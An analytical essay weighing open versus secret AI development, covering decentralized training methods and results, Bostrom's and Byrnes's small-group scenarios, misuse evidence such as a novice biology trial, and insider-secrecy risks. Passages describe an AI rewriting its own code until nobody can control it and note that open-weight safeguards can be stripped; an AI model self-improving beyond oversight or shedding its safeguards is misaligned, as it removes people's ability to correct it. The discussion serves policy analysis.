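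OpenCog's design suited volunteers badly. Goertzel's theory relies on what he calls cognitive synergy, in which several methods of learning and reasoning help each other when one gets stuck. A contributor who improves one method can't easily tell whether the whole system has become more intelligent until the others work as well. Linux was useful to its own developers within months, so they could see at once whether a change helped. People have much less reason to keep fixing an unfinished general intelligence. Goertzel's companies and research grants also paid for much of the work, so OpenCog was closer to a small institution with public code than to a mass movement.

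Openness may have had little to do with OpenCog's failure. Cyc, which began in 1984, also tried to build general intelligence from explicit knowledge and rules. It had paid staff and kept most of its work private, and it did not produce AGI either. The language models that overtook both projects learn from huge amounts of text, using far more compute than either project had. OpenCog is a single failure of a particular technical approach, so we can't conclude from it that every open AGI project would fail.

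### Which tasks suit which kind of organisation

| Feature of the task | Favours a network | Favours an institution |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Parts that work separately | Parts that constantly affect each other |
| Checking | Quick tests on an ordinary computer | Long or expensive tests |
| Usefulness | Contributors can use early versions | Nothing works until the end |
| Knowledge | Many users know different problems | A few specialists know most of what matters |
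| Upkeep | People enjoy the work or need the result | Dull work that someone must do on time |
| Equipment | Contributors already own it | One owner must buy it and keep it running |

By the criteria in this table, some parts of AI development suit volunteer networks and others suit institutions. The program llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, suits a network well. Georgi Gerganov started it in March 2023, shortly after Meta's first Llama weights leaked, and hundreds of people have since contributed. Someone who owns an unusual laptop can make the program faster on that machine, test the change the same evening and benefit from it. Volunteers can also write test questions, clean datasets and look for faults in models that others have trained.

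Training a frontier model suits an institution better than a volunteer network. Each adjustment to the weights builds on the previous one, and a poor choice of data or settings can waste weeks of computing on thousands of chips. A volunteer can't improve one layer separately and expect it to work with the rest, because all the layers are trained together.

Equipment is the hardest requirement for volunteers to meet, unless they can combine their own machines to do the work of a data centre. If they can't, a network that wants to train a frontier model has to borrow chips from an institution, which can stop lending them.

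## Whether volunteer networks can train advanced AI

Volunteers who want to train a large model without borrowing a data centre have to connect their own machines over the internet. When many chips train one model, each usually holds a copy of it and processes different text, and the chips combine their updates after every step so that the copies don't drift apart. In a data centre this happens several times a second, according to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, an article on the news site Transformer. Volunteers' machines therefore can't work separately for weeks before someone merges the results, the way Linux programmers can.

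### How long an update takes to send

Suppose a model has 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each. An update can change every weight, so it is as large as the model itself: 140 gigabytes, or 1,120,000 megabits. A 100-megabit internet line would need

1,120,000 / 100 = 11,200 seconds

to send it, or about 3.1 hours. At that rate, sending the updates for 100,000 training steps would take 35 years, without counting the time to receive everyone else's. Servers in a data centre exchange tens of gigabytes a second, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, so they could send the same update in seconds.

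If the machines exchange updates only once every 500 steps, the average sending time falls to about 22 seconds a step (11,200 seconds / 500). Sending then takes 26 days over the 100,000 steps, which is manageable if the model still learns well when its copies go 500 steps without exchanging updates.

### How DiLoCo works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, tested this at Google DeepMind. In their method, a worker is a machine or a group of closely connected machines that can train a whole copy of the model. Training repeats five steps:

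1. Every worker starts with the same weights and its own share of the data.
2. Each worker trains its copy alone for 500 steps.
3. Each worker calculates how far its weights have moved from the starting point.
4. The workers average these changes.
5. A second algorithm, the outer optimizer, uses the average to update the shared weights, and every worker begins again from the result.

For example, suppose a weight starts at 0.50 and three workers finish with 0.44, 0.47 and 0.53. The changes are −0.06, −0.03 and +0.03, which average −0.02, so simple averaging would give 0.48. The outer optimizer also takes earlier rounds into account, so if they lowered the weight too, it moves the weight somewhat below 0.48.

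In Douillard and colleagues' main experiment, eight workers trained a model with 150 million weights. The model trained with DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower means better text prediction), slightly better than the 15.30 of a model that used the same compute and data but combined updates at every step. Communicating every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 made perplexity only 2.9% worse.

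The largest model in these experiments had 400 million weights, so the results did not show that the method would work for a model a hundred times larger. The method also gets less efficient as workers join. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses figures from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) to estimate that going from one worker to eight sets training back as much as cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 workers would need about six times as much compute as a data centre to train an equally good model.

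### What later methods added

Later researchers made the updates smaller. In a method called SparseLoCo, each worker divides its changes into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest from each block. It uses 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 bits for its position, so a block takes 896 bits, a 146-fold reduction from the 131,072 needed to send every change at 32 bits. The worker keeps the changes it didn't send and adds most of their value to the next round, so small changes in a consistent direction eventually get sent. An update for a 72-billion-weight model shrinks to about 2 gigabytes, which takes under three minutes to send over a 100-megabit line.

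Workers can also keep training while they communicate, as in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), which synchronises one part of the model at a time. Together with smaller updates, this reduces the bandwidth needed about a hundredfold compared with ordinary training, according to Epoch AI.

None of this helps a volunteer whose machine can't hold the model. The best consumer graphics cards have 32 gigabytes of memory, but the 70-billion-weight model takes up 140 gigabytes, and training it needs several times more. The company Pluralis Research therefore gives each machine only a few of the model's layers. Each machine runs its layers, compresses the intermediate results about a hundredfold, and passes them to the next machine. Wider models suit this approach better, because doubling a model's width doubles the data passed between machines but roughly quadruples the computation.

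### Projects that split cleanly

Volunteer computing has worked best when the machines hardly need to communicate. Folding@home simulates how proteins move by sending many small jobs to volunteers' computers. If someone switches off a computer, the project can reassign the job. When people joined in 2020 to help study the coronavirus, the network reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, which Epoch AI says was more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life, had earlier used over 5 million computers, according to Gensyn, a company that promotes decentralised AI training.

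The chess program Stockfish uses volunteers' computers to test proposed changes. A useful change may raise its score against the previous version from 50% to only 50.3%, so it takes tens of thousands of games to tell the improvement from luck. Any computer can play some of these games separately and send back the results, which are very small files.

Leela Chess Zero went further and trained a neural network. In December 2017 DeepMind described AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, but did not release its weights. Volunteers started Leela a few weeks later to reproduce the method. Their computers downloaded the latest network, played games with it and uploaded the moves, and a central server trained the network on those games. In May 2019 Leela beat Stockfish in the final of a leading computer chess championship. The published method was therefore enough for volunteers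 to reproduce DeepMind's result in about a year and a half.

Chess suited this approach unusually well. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate AlphaZero's games and only 64 to train the neural network, so almost all the hardware did work that volunteers could share. The neural network also fitted on a home graphics card, and the rules of chess determine who won each game. Language models first learn from existing text, and at that stage training takes most of the compute.

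### Volunteers with borrowed chips

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. They assembled and published an 825-gigabyte collection of text called the Pile, then released GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, in 2022. The volunteers wrote the code and prepared the data, which a dispersed network can do well, but Google lent the chips for GPT-J and the cloud company CoreWeave supplied those for GPT-NeoX-20B. In 2023 EleutherAI became a non-profit institute with paid staff.

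BLOOM, released in July 2022, matched GPT-3 in size, with 176 billion weights. More than a thousand researchers from dozens of countries joined the project, which Hugging Face coordinated. They chose and documented text in 46 human languages and studied the model's social effects. Many took part while holding jobs at universities or companies. The French state provided the Jean Zay supercomputer near Paris, where a much smaller engineering team trained the model on 384 chips for almost four months. BLOOM did somewhat worse than the original GPT-3 on English tests, though it covered many languages that GPT-3 handled badly.

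The two projects show that volunteers can do much of the work of building a large model. But each needed an institution to provide the chips, and neither model was at the frontier when it was released.

### Models trained over the internet

Since 2024, several groups have trained larger language models on machines in different places. Companies have led the main efforts, and few participants resemble Folding@home's volunteers.

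The table below gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. The scores come from *Covenant-72B*, for which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) tested all the models in the same way, without giving them example questions. Most of the compute figures are the number of weights times the number of training tokens times six, because training takes about six operations per weight for each token.

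| Model | Weights | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 | Approved participants |
| Consilience (first run) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | Anyone with powerful enough servers |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² | – | Anyone with suitable hardware, up to a limit |
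| Llama 2 70B, for comparison | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | Nobody outside Meta |

The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024, using DiLoCo with 100 steps between updates on at most 112 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. Members of the public could contribute only by renting H100s through the company's platform, at about $20 an hour, according to Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?*. The model scored under 33 on MMLU, where guessing scores about 25, while Meta's Llama 2 7B, released in 2023 with fewer weights, scored 41.7. But Llama 2 7B had trained on twice as many tokens, so training over the internet doesn't explain the whole difference.

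INTELLECT-2, from 2025, worked more like Leela. More than 800 nodes generated attempts at problems, and separate machines used the scored attempts to train the model through reinforcement learning. This suits the internet because a machine can keep generating attempts with a slightly outdated model while new weights arrive. Generating attempts used four times as much compute as training. But the project started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights that Alibaba had already trained, and INTELLECT-2 scored about the same as QwQ on benchmarks, according to the essay *Prime Intellect's case for decentralized AI*. Prime Intellect trained its successor, INTELLECT-3, on centralised hardware.

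Covenant-72B is the strongest of the internet-trained models in the table. It scored slightly higher than Llama 2 70B on MMLU after training on about half as much text. It did worse on some tests of common sense, including HellaSwag, where it scored 80.6 and Llama 2 70B scored 84.3. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't control for differences in data and training recipe. Better data could explain some of the result, since Covenant AI could use datasets that did not exist when Meta trained Llama 2.

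Covenant AI did not approve participants in advance, so it used a program called a validator to exclude bad updates. The validator tested a sample of updates by checking whether they made the model better at predicting text. It also compared how much each update improved the model on the data it had assigned to that participant and on other data, which helped expose people who copied someone else's update. The best-scoring participants contributed to the next version of the model and earned rewards through Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network.

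The project expected each participant to supply at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Eight of these chips cost several hundred thousand dollars and draw several times as much power as an average home, so the participants were not hobbyists. At least 70 took part over the whole run, and an average of about 17 contributed to each update.

The participants' connections may also have been faster than the paper suggests. Each round consisted of 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication. At the stated maximum download speed of 500 megabits a second, downloading 2 gigabytes from each of 19 other participants would take about ten minutes. The stated speed may be in megabytes a second instead, which would be eight times as fast.

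A rival company, 0G Labs (2026), said in a press release that it had trained a larger model, with 107 billion weights, in July 2025, using technology developed with China Mobile. The company also promised to retrain the model publicly and publish the weights and test results. Until outsiders can examine those, the claim is weak evidence of what such training can achieve.

### Training on consumer graphics cards

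The Pluralis-8B run in May and June 2026 came closer to pooling ordinary people's machines. Over 40 days, 330 outside machines took part, with about 60 connected at a time. More than half had one of Nvidia's top gaming cards, the RTX 4090 or RTX 5090. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the training. But the median machine had 504 gigabytes of RAM, many times more than a normal home computer, so many of the machines were probably servers.

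The system processed 63% as many tokens per unit of available computing power as a conventional H100 cluster. Avraham and colleagues also found that the model learned almost as well as one trained on a dedicated cluster, judging by its errors on the training text. However, the comparison model used the same compression and covered less than half the training steps. The comparison therefore shows that unreliable home connections did little further harm, but not how much the compression harmed learning.

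Pluralis's own machines ran the first and last parts of the model, supplying about 30% of the computing power, and helped with every part in between. The company also decided which machines could join and what each would do. Of the 612 internet addresses that asked to join, 208 succeeded at least once. The rest failed mostly because Pluralis had limited the number of places, so at this scale it had more volunteers than it could use.

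Projects with less company involvement have been much smaller. In 2021, about 40 volunteers trained a Bengali language model with 18 million weights, using their own computers and free cloud services. In 2026, CrowdGPT released *Crowd-v1*, a model with about 658 million weights, but the weights were random and volunteers had yet to train them.

### How far behind the frontier

Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (July 2026) claims that decentralised training has overcome every major objection, including scalability. It says Pluralis used thousands of chips, but the company's own report gives 330 outside machines. The amount of compute used also contradicts the essay's claim about scalability.

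INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. At an estimated 6 FLOP per parameter per token, its training took 6 × 10²² FLOP. In September 2025, Epoch AI's largest published estimate for any model was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 8,000 times as much. Covenant-72B narrows the gap to about 1,000-fold, but that comparison uses the same, now older, estimate. Pluralis-8B, the most accessible of the large runs, used about half as much compute as INTELLECT-1.

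In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in decentralised training had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both rates continued, decentralised projects would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI concluded that bandwidth probably won't prevent this soon, but that the projects probably won't gather enough compute to catch up this decade.

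Epoch AI uses two existing networks to estimate how large volunteer networks could grow. Folding@home's peak computing power, if used for AI training for 100 days, would have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the amount used for GPT-4. That assumes the machines could train a model as efficiently as they ran separate simulations, which they almost certainly couldn't. Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of computing equipment. The same money spent on AI hardware could support a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than the largest training runs of 2025.

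These comparisons suggest that decentralised runs could use 50 to 5,000 times as much compute as they did in 2025. At the current growth rate of 20-fold a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years, not the three to six years estimated in the analysis. Growth may therefore have to slow before these projects reach the frontier.

The Bitcoin example also depends on payment, since people buy the machines expecting to make money. Covenant's participants received rewards too. A training network as large as Bitcoin's would consist of paid suppliers, who would invest far more money than Folding@home's volunteers gave. To attract that investment, the network would have to earn money from the finished model or persuade people to keep buying its tokens.

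Better methods for training across distant machines also help large companies. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community training over the internet from training by one company across several of its own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over about a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Such a company can install fast private cables and identical chips, so it can spread out its electricity demand without most of the problems that volunteers face.

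Reinforcement learning gives volunteers a better chance of catching up. If developers spend a growing share of their compute on generating attempts at problems, more of the work will resemble Folding@home's. That work will still require tasks whose answers a program can check and computers large enough to run the model, and Kimi K3 is already far too large for a home computer.

### Open models from closed projects

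Companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba train the strongest open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by months, so that gap is weak evidence of what volunteers can build. The companies' employees choose the data, run the experiments and decide whether to publish the weights. Outsiders can download the published models, but they can't join the training or stop a company from keeping its next model secret.

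A network can also combine open participation with closed weights. Pluralis designs its system so that each participant holds only part of the model, which is meant to keep the model's commercial value within the network that trained it. Avraham and colleagues say that no single party ever has all the weights. But Pluralis ran machines for every part of the model and saved copies throughout the run, so the company could have assembled the full model.

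Letting anyone contribute also doesn't give contributors control. After the Covenant-72B run, Covenant AI left Bittensor and accused one of the network's founders of having much more power than its decentralised image suggested. The cryptocurrency news site BTC-ECHO reported in *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* that nobody had independently confirmed the allegations. Even if they are false, a participant who supplies chips for a reward has no more say over the model than a cloud provider has over a customer's model, unless the project's rules grant it.

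If companies stopped publishing weights, people could keep using the models they had already downloaded, and volunteers could fine-tune them, as Prime Intellect did with QwQ. But volunteers would have to train any new base model themselves. Covenant-72B used paid participants and data-centre chips, and it roughly matched Llama 2 70B almost three years after Meta released that model. On that evidence, outsiders would wait years for an open equivalent of a new frontier model, instead of months as they do now.

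## Whether openness lets a small outside group build a dangerous system

Volunteers who train models over the internet are years behind the frontier, mainly because they have too few chips. But a small group might still get an advanced system by discovering a cheaper way to build one, or by downloading one that a company has already built and changing it. Openness helps with both, though they require very different skills and resources.

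### When only the last idea is missing

In Bostrom's scenario, a "guy in a garage" could win a race to advanced AI because all the necessary ideas except the last are public. A group's chance of finding that last idea is roughly proportional to its size. If every developer works in secret, each has to find all the ideas itself, and a large group's advantage grows with each additional idea required.

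The formula comes from his simple model of key ideas. If each researcher finds a given idea at a rate of *r* a year, then *n* researchers working together for *y* years find all *k* ideas with a probability of

(1 − e^(−*rny*))^*k*.

When the chances are small, this is close to (*rny*)^*k*, so a group with ten times as many people has 10^*k* times the chance. The table shows the chance of success in one year if *r* is 1 in 10,000.

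| What the group must find | Group of 10 | Group of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Three ideas, all in-house | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| One final idea | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

The small group has a thousandth of the large group's chance when it needs three ideas, and a tenth when it needs one.

There may also be many more small groups than large ones. Suppose 1,000 groups of ten compete with ten groups of a hundred, and one group succeeds. If each group has to come up with three ideas itself, the chance that the winner is a small group is about 9%. That chance rises to about 91% if each group has to come up with only the final idea, because the small groups contain ten of every eleven researchers.

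The formula counts only people and assumes that a group with the right ideas can use them at once. That requires what Bostrom calls a hardware overhang, meaning that enough compute is already available for the finished design to work. If chips are scarce, he expects openness to favour whoever is already rich and powerful. Once everyone has the same algorithms, groups differ mainly in compute and data, and a small group is less likely to acquire most of the world's chips than to have a brilliant idea. In 2017, he thought it was unclear whether hardware or software would be the bottleneck.

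### One decisive idea or thousands of small ones

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), long expected software to be the bottleneck. In his scenario, as the critical essay *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* summarises it, a team discovers the key insights behind intelligence and builds a roughly human-level AI. The AI then rewrites its own code until it far surpasses people, perhaps within days. The team can be small because success depends entirely on those insights.

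The economist Robin Hanson debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008 on a blog they both wrote for. He argued that progress usually comes from many modest improvements, and that a capable mind depends more on a huge stock of knowledge and tools than on an elegant design. He thought no small team could produce all of that alone, so he expected many developers to advance together by borrowing and trading what they built.

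The history of language models partly supports both of them. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the measured gain in training efficiency to two changes, so the gain was far more concentrated than Hanson's account suggests. One of those changes, the transformer, came from a paper with only eight authors. But language models get their abilities from enormous amounts of human writing, as Hanson might have predicted, and the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of compute used. DeepSeek's most useful innovations also work best at scale, according to Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities*. A few people can come up with such an idea, but they need a large developer's chips to get its full benefit.

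Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, accepts that language models need huge resources but doubts that they will ever lead to superintelligence. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) restates a version of Yudkowsky's scenario in which a different kind of algorithm leads to superintelligence. He cites the human brain as evidence that such an algorithm exists. The brain's design has to fit in a fairly small genome, yet people with that one design invented farming, science and computers.

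Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card would be enough to train such an AI from scratch to human level. He also guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. In the scenario *AI 2027*, he says, language models make the same progress after millions of person-years. Once the method was known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could use it.

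Byrnes thinks such an AI will come out of open research, in which people experiment with small models and post their papers and code online, and he considers it hopeless to regulate them. He sees only one way to deliberately slow the last stage, which is for one group to have a long lead and keep its algorithm very secret, and he expects that to delay it by months at best.

His numbers are guesses, and he says his compute number rests largely on his opinions about what the brain is computing. In the discussion under *Foom & Doom 1*, one reader objects that only intuition supports the claim that an obscure small group will suddenly reach the frontier. Another points out that several rival designs have matched the transformer without substantially beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. A third replies that all designs within this approach may share a limit that a different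 approach could escape.

The brain shows that an efficient learning algorithm is possible, but not that anyone is close to finding one. Byrnes notes that decades of work and billions of dollars have so far failed to produce one. He also concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear in a sudden breakthrough that could have come many years earlier, though he offers wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. Trends in language models can't refute him, because he predicts a break from them. If he is right, Bostrom's hardware overhang already exists unnoticed. For today's systems, the cost of training is a better guide to what a small group could build.

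### What it costs to build one

Even DeepSeek-V3, which is famous for its low training cost, took 2.788 million hours of chip time for its final training run, Epoch AI reports, compared with 30.84 million hours on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A group with eight of DeepSeek's chips would need about 40 years to repeat that run. Renting chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3's run and $62 million for Llama's, not counting staff or failed experiments.

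A reader of Byrnes's post estimated that 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, cost roughly $200,000 in 2025. A few well-off people could now pay for a training run of that size. But at the same price, the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train the largest model in Epoch AI's September 2025 estimates would cost about $330 million. Few small groups have that much money, so the hardware condition in Bostrom's argument does not hold for frontier language models.

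Openness may later let a small outside group build a model as capable as today's, because the compute needed to reach a fixed capability keeps falling. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that this compute halved about every eight months, with a wide 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes compares this estimate with two others, and all three imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of roughly three or four each year.

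MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a much faster rate. It finds that the compute needed to match an earlier model falls 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on the method of averaging. The author forecasts a fall of about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A commenter on the LessWrong version objects that a few inefficient models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, produce most of the effect. Their developers used a great deal of compute to make up for weaker methods, so later models could match them with much less.

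These rates give very different estimates of how long a small group would have to wait to match a frontier model. The frontier run above used about 1,700 times as much compute as $200,000 would buy. The reader who gave that price also expected it to fall to about $30,000 in five years, or about 1.5-fold a year. If better methods also cut the compute needed threefold a year, a $200,000 run could match the 2025 frontier model after about five years. If they cut it 20-fold a year, it would take a little over two years.

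A small group would probably wait longer than this, because it can use only methods others have published, and many of those save less compute in small training runs than in large ones. But secrecy might not lengthen the wait by much. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this dependence on scale as moderate evidence that efforts to limit algorithmic progress will fail unless they also limit compute.

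By the time a small group can afford to build a system as capable as today's best, the large developers will have better ones. But a model that can help someone cause a disaster can still do so after a better model comes out, so the large developers' lead protects people only if the newer systems are good at defence.

### Adapting a released model

A group that downloads an open-weight model needs none of the ideas behind it, so *k* in Bostrom's formula is 0, and any positive number to the power of 0 is 1. One person gets the same finished model as a laboratory with a thousand researchers. The model comes out within months of the closed models it matches, so that person does not have to wait years to train one.

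Changing the model also takes little compute. Fine-tuning uses six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for each token, so fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is 1/200,000 of the compute Meta used to train Llama 2 70B.

People who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards. An overview of open models by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists this among the main risks. It adds that developers can't withdraw a model after release or control how others use or alter it.

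What a small group can do with a downloaded model depends mostly on how capable the developer made it. Removing the safeguards stops the model from refusing dangerous questions but does not add knowledge, so its answers might be detailed or useless, and only tests with the safeguards off can show which. Fine-tuning can add some specialist ability, but the group has to supply the specialist data.

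For language models, publishing weights creates a much more immediate risk than the one in Bostrom's argument, which is about publishing methods. Published methods mainly help organisations with plenty of compute.

### Novices in a laboratory

How much a capable model adds to the danger depends on what stops people from doing harm now. A model could supply information they lack, but it will help less if they lack practical skill, good equipment or patience.

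*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of LLM assistance for novices in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025 the researchers gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless type common in gene therapy. Participants worked alone, without written procedures or training in the tasks.

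The researchers randomly assigned people to two groups. One could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

Access to AI made no clear difference to how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters, or it might have more than doubled it.

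Other results suggest modest help. In the group with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and more people in the AI group reached each of 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and the range includes no effect.

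The models were weakest on the task that depended on exact DNA sequences, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the weeks, those with AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped them.

A determined group could take longer than the trial's eight weeks, divide up the work or include a trained biologist. The models tested are also old. By April 2026 an open-weight model had overtaken GPT-5, so anyone can download a model about as capable overall as those in the trial. The trial therefore gives some reassurance about novices working alone with the open-weight models of early 2026. It is much weaker evidence about today's best closed models, which open-weight developers will probably match within months.

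### One engineer and 64 copies of Claude

AI has given small teams far more help with software. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript. In May 2026 he used AI agents to translate its code from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the job covered 535,496 lines of code and took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude running at peak. He estimates that three engineers who already knew the code would have needed about a year.

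Sumner first spent about three hours working out rules for converting Zig patterns into Rust, then tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file, two more looked for mistakes, and a fourth fixed them. The two reviewers saw only the changes, not the reasoning behind them. When the agents kept making the same kind of mistake, Sumner changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

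The new version introduced 19 known faults, and the team has fixed them all. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has used the new version since June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of this in the copy on his computer.

A small outside group would struggle to repeat the feat on a new kind of AI. Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself. He also had a working program to copy, and automatic tests with more than a million checks that showed the agents their mistakes. Nobody has such tests for a system that doesn't exist yet, and the agents were translating a design, which is easier than inventing one.

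Sumner was also an insider. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model it had not yet released. The work would have cost about $165,000 at public prices, but Willison notes that Anthropic's employees don't pay for their tokens. Anthropic also benefits when its model looks good, although the published code and tests make Sumner's account easier to check than most company claims.

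In Bostrom's formula, AI agents act like extra researchers. If they make everyone ten times as productive, a group of ten that needs three in-house ideas becomes 1,000 times as likely to succeed as before, but still has only a thousandth of the chance of a group of 100 with the same agents. Large developers may gain more from agents than small groups do, because they have better unreleased models and more chips to run them on. So AI assistance could make a small group much more likely to produce a dangerous result without making it likely to do so before a large developer.

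### Do malicious groups lack the skill?

Goertzel and Pitt offer some reassurance about deliberate misuse. They wrote in 2012 that the many existing terrorist groups make little use of the many very dangerous technologies already described in public sources. They think this is because the people who join such groups can seldom turn published knowledge into a working system.

History mostly supports this argument, with serious exceptions. In 1995 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained chemists and plenty of money, killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Its attempts to use biological weapons are not known to have hurt anyone. The FBI concluded that a single army scientist sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Both cases involved people with professional training, which fits the argument, but they also show that such people sometimes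 want to kill.

A good record is only limited evidence that a rare disaster is unlikely. If a particular kind of attack had almost a 6% chance of happening each year, there would still be about a 5% chance of going 50 years without one. Goertzel and Pitt admit that they can't estimate how much protection the shortage of skill provides.

AI could weaken that protection, because a group that can't recruit an engineer can download a model. The biology trial suggests that in 2025 AI help did not turn many novices into competent laboratory workers. Sumner's experience suggests that AI helps experts much more, at least where a computer can check the work. The greatest worry may therefore be a lone expert who once needed a team. People asked to join a team might refuse or go to the police, and the expert could avoid that risk by using a model without safeguards.

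Hacking is more like Sumner's work than like the biology trial, because an attacker can often see immediately whether an attempt has worked. I expect AI to ease the shortage of skill in hacking first.

The argument that terrorists are short of engineers also applies only to people who intend harm. Byrnes is concerned about skilled, mostly well-meaning researchers, and fears that one of them will build something nobody can control.

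### What defenders gain

Defenders can use open models too. CSET notes that when anyone can inspect and alter a model, more people can find and fix its flaws. People who protect other systems can also run an open-weight model on their own machines and adapt it without asking a company for permission.

The Bun team's later work shows how useful AI can be for defence. After the translation, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review on the code. It also set up a program that continuously tests Bun with unusual inputs. When an input causes a failure, Claude proposes a repair and a person reviews it. By July the program had run about 100 billion tests, which led to around 15 proposed repairs.

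But Claude is a closed model. Defenders who can buy access to a better closed model gain little from an open one, unless the closed model refuses the work, as happened to Hugging Face. Openness matters most to defenders who lack that access or can't send their data to another company.

Defence also works better in some fields than in others. A programmer who fixes a software flaw can send the fix to every user almost free, though users who are slow to install it remain exposed. A new disease is harder to stop. A model might help design a vaccine in days, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions of patients.

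Bostrom imagines an organism that is cheap to engineer and could devastate the natural environment, but is far too expensive to protect against. He expects that if enough independent groups could make it, one of them would eventually release it, perhaps by accident. If each group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of a release that year is about 0.05% with five groups and about 63% with 10,000. In that situation, giving everyone the same tools would increase the danger far more than it would improve the defence.

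## Whether secrecy puts a dangerous system in the hands of a few insiders

Secrecy can keep a dangerous system away from careless or malicious outsiders, but not from the people who built it. It also leaves hardly anyone else able to check what those people do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, used to think openness was worse for humanity than secrecy. In the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), he explained why he had changed his mind.

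### A few dozen judges

By AGI, Kokotajlo means an AI at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task. His argument has four steps:

1. New capabilities exist inside a company for some time before the public hears of them. He guesses that the gap is typically three to nine months.
2. The leaders of a company with AGI will try to keep it secret for longer than that, while using it to build more powerful systems.
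3. Only a few dozen people will then be responsible for finding out whether the system is safe, and a similarly small group of company leaders and government officials will decide which of their warnings to act on.
4. That group will probably judge a dangerous system to be safe. If the system really is safe, the group will have more power than any before it.

The leaders might keep the project secret because they fear a public backlash, faster competitors, or a government that could shut it down. Kokotajlo nevertheless expects them to tell the White House. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might stop it, but one who already supported it would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor.

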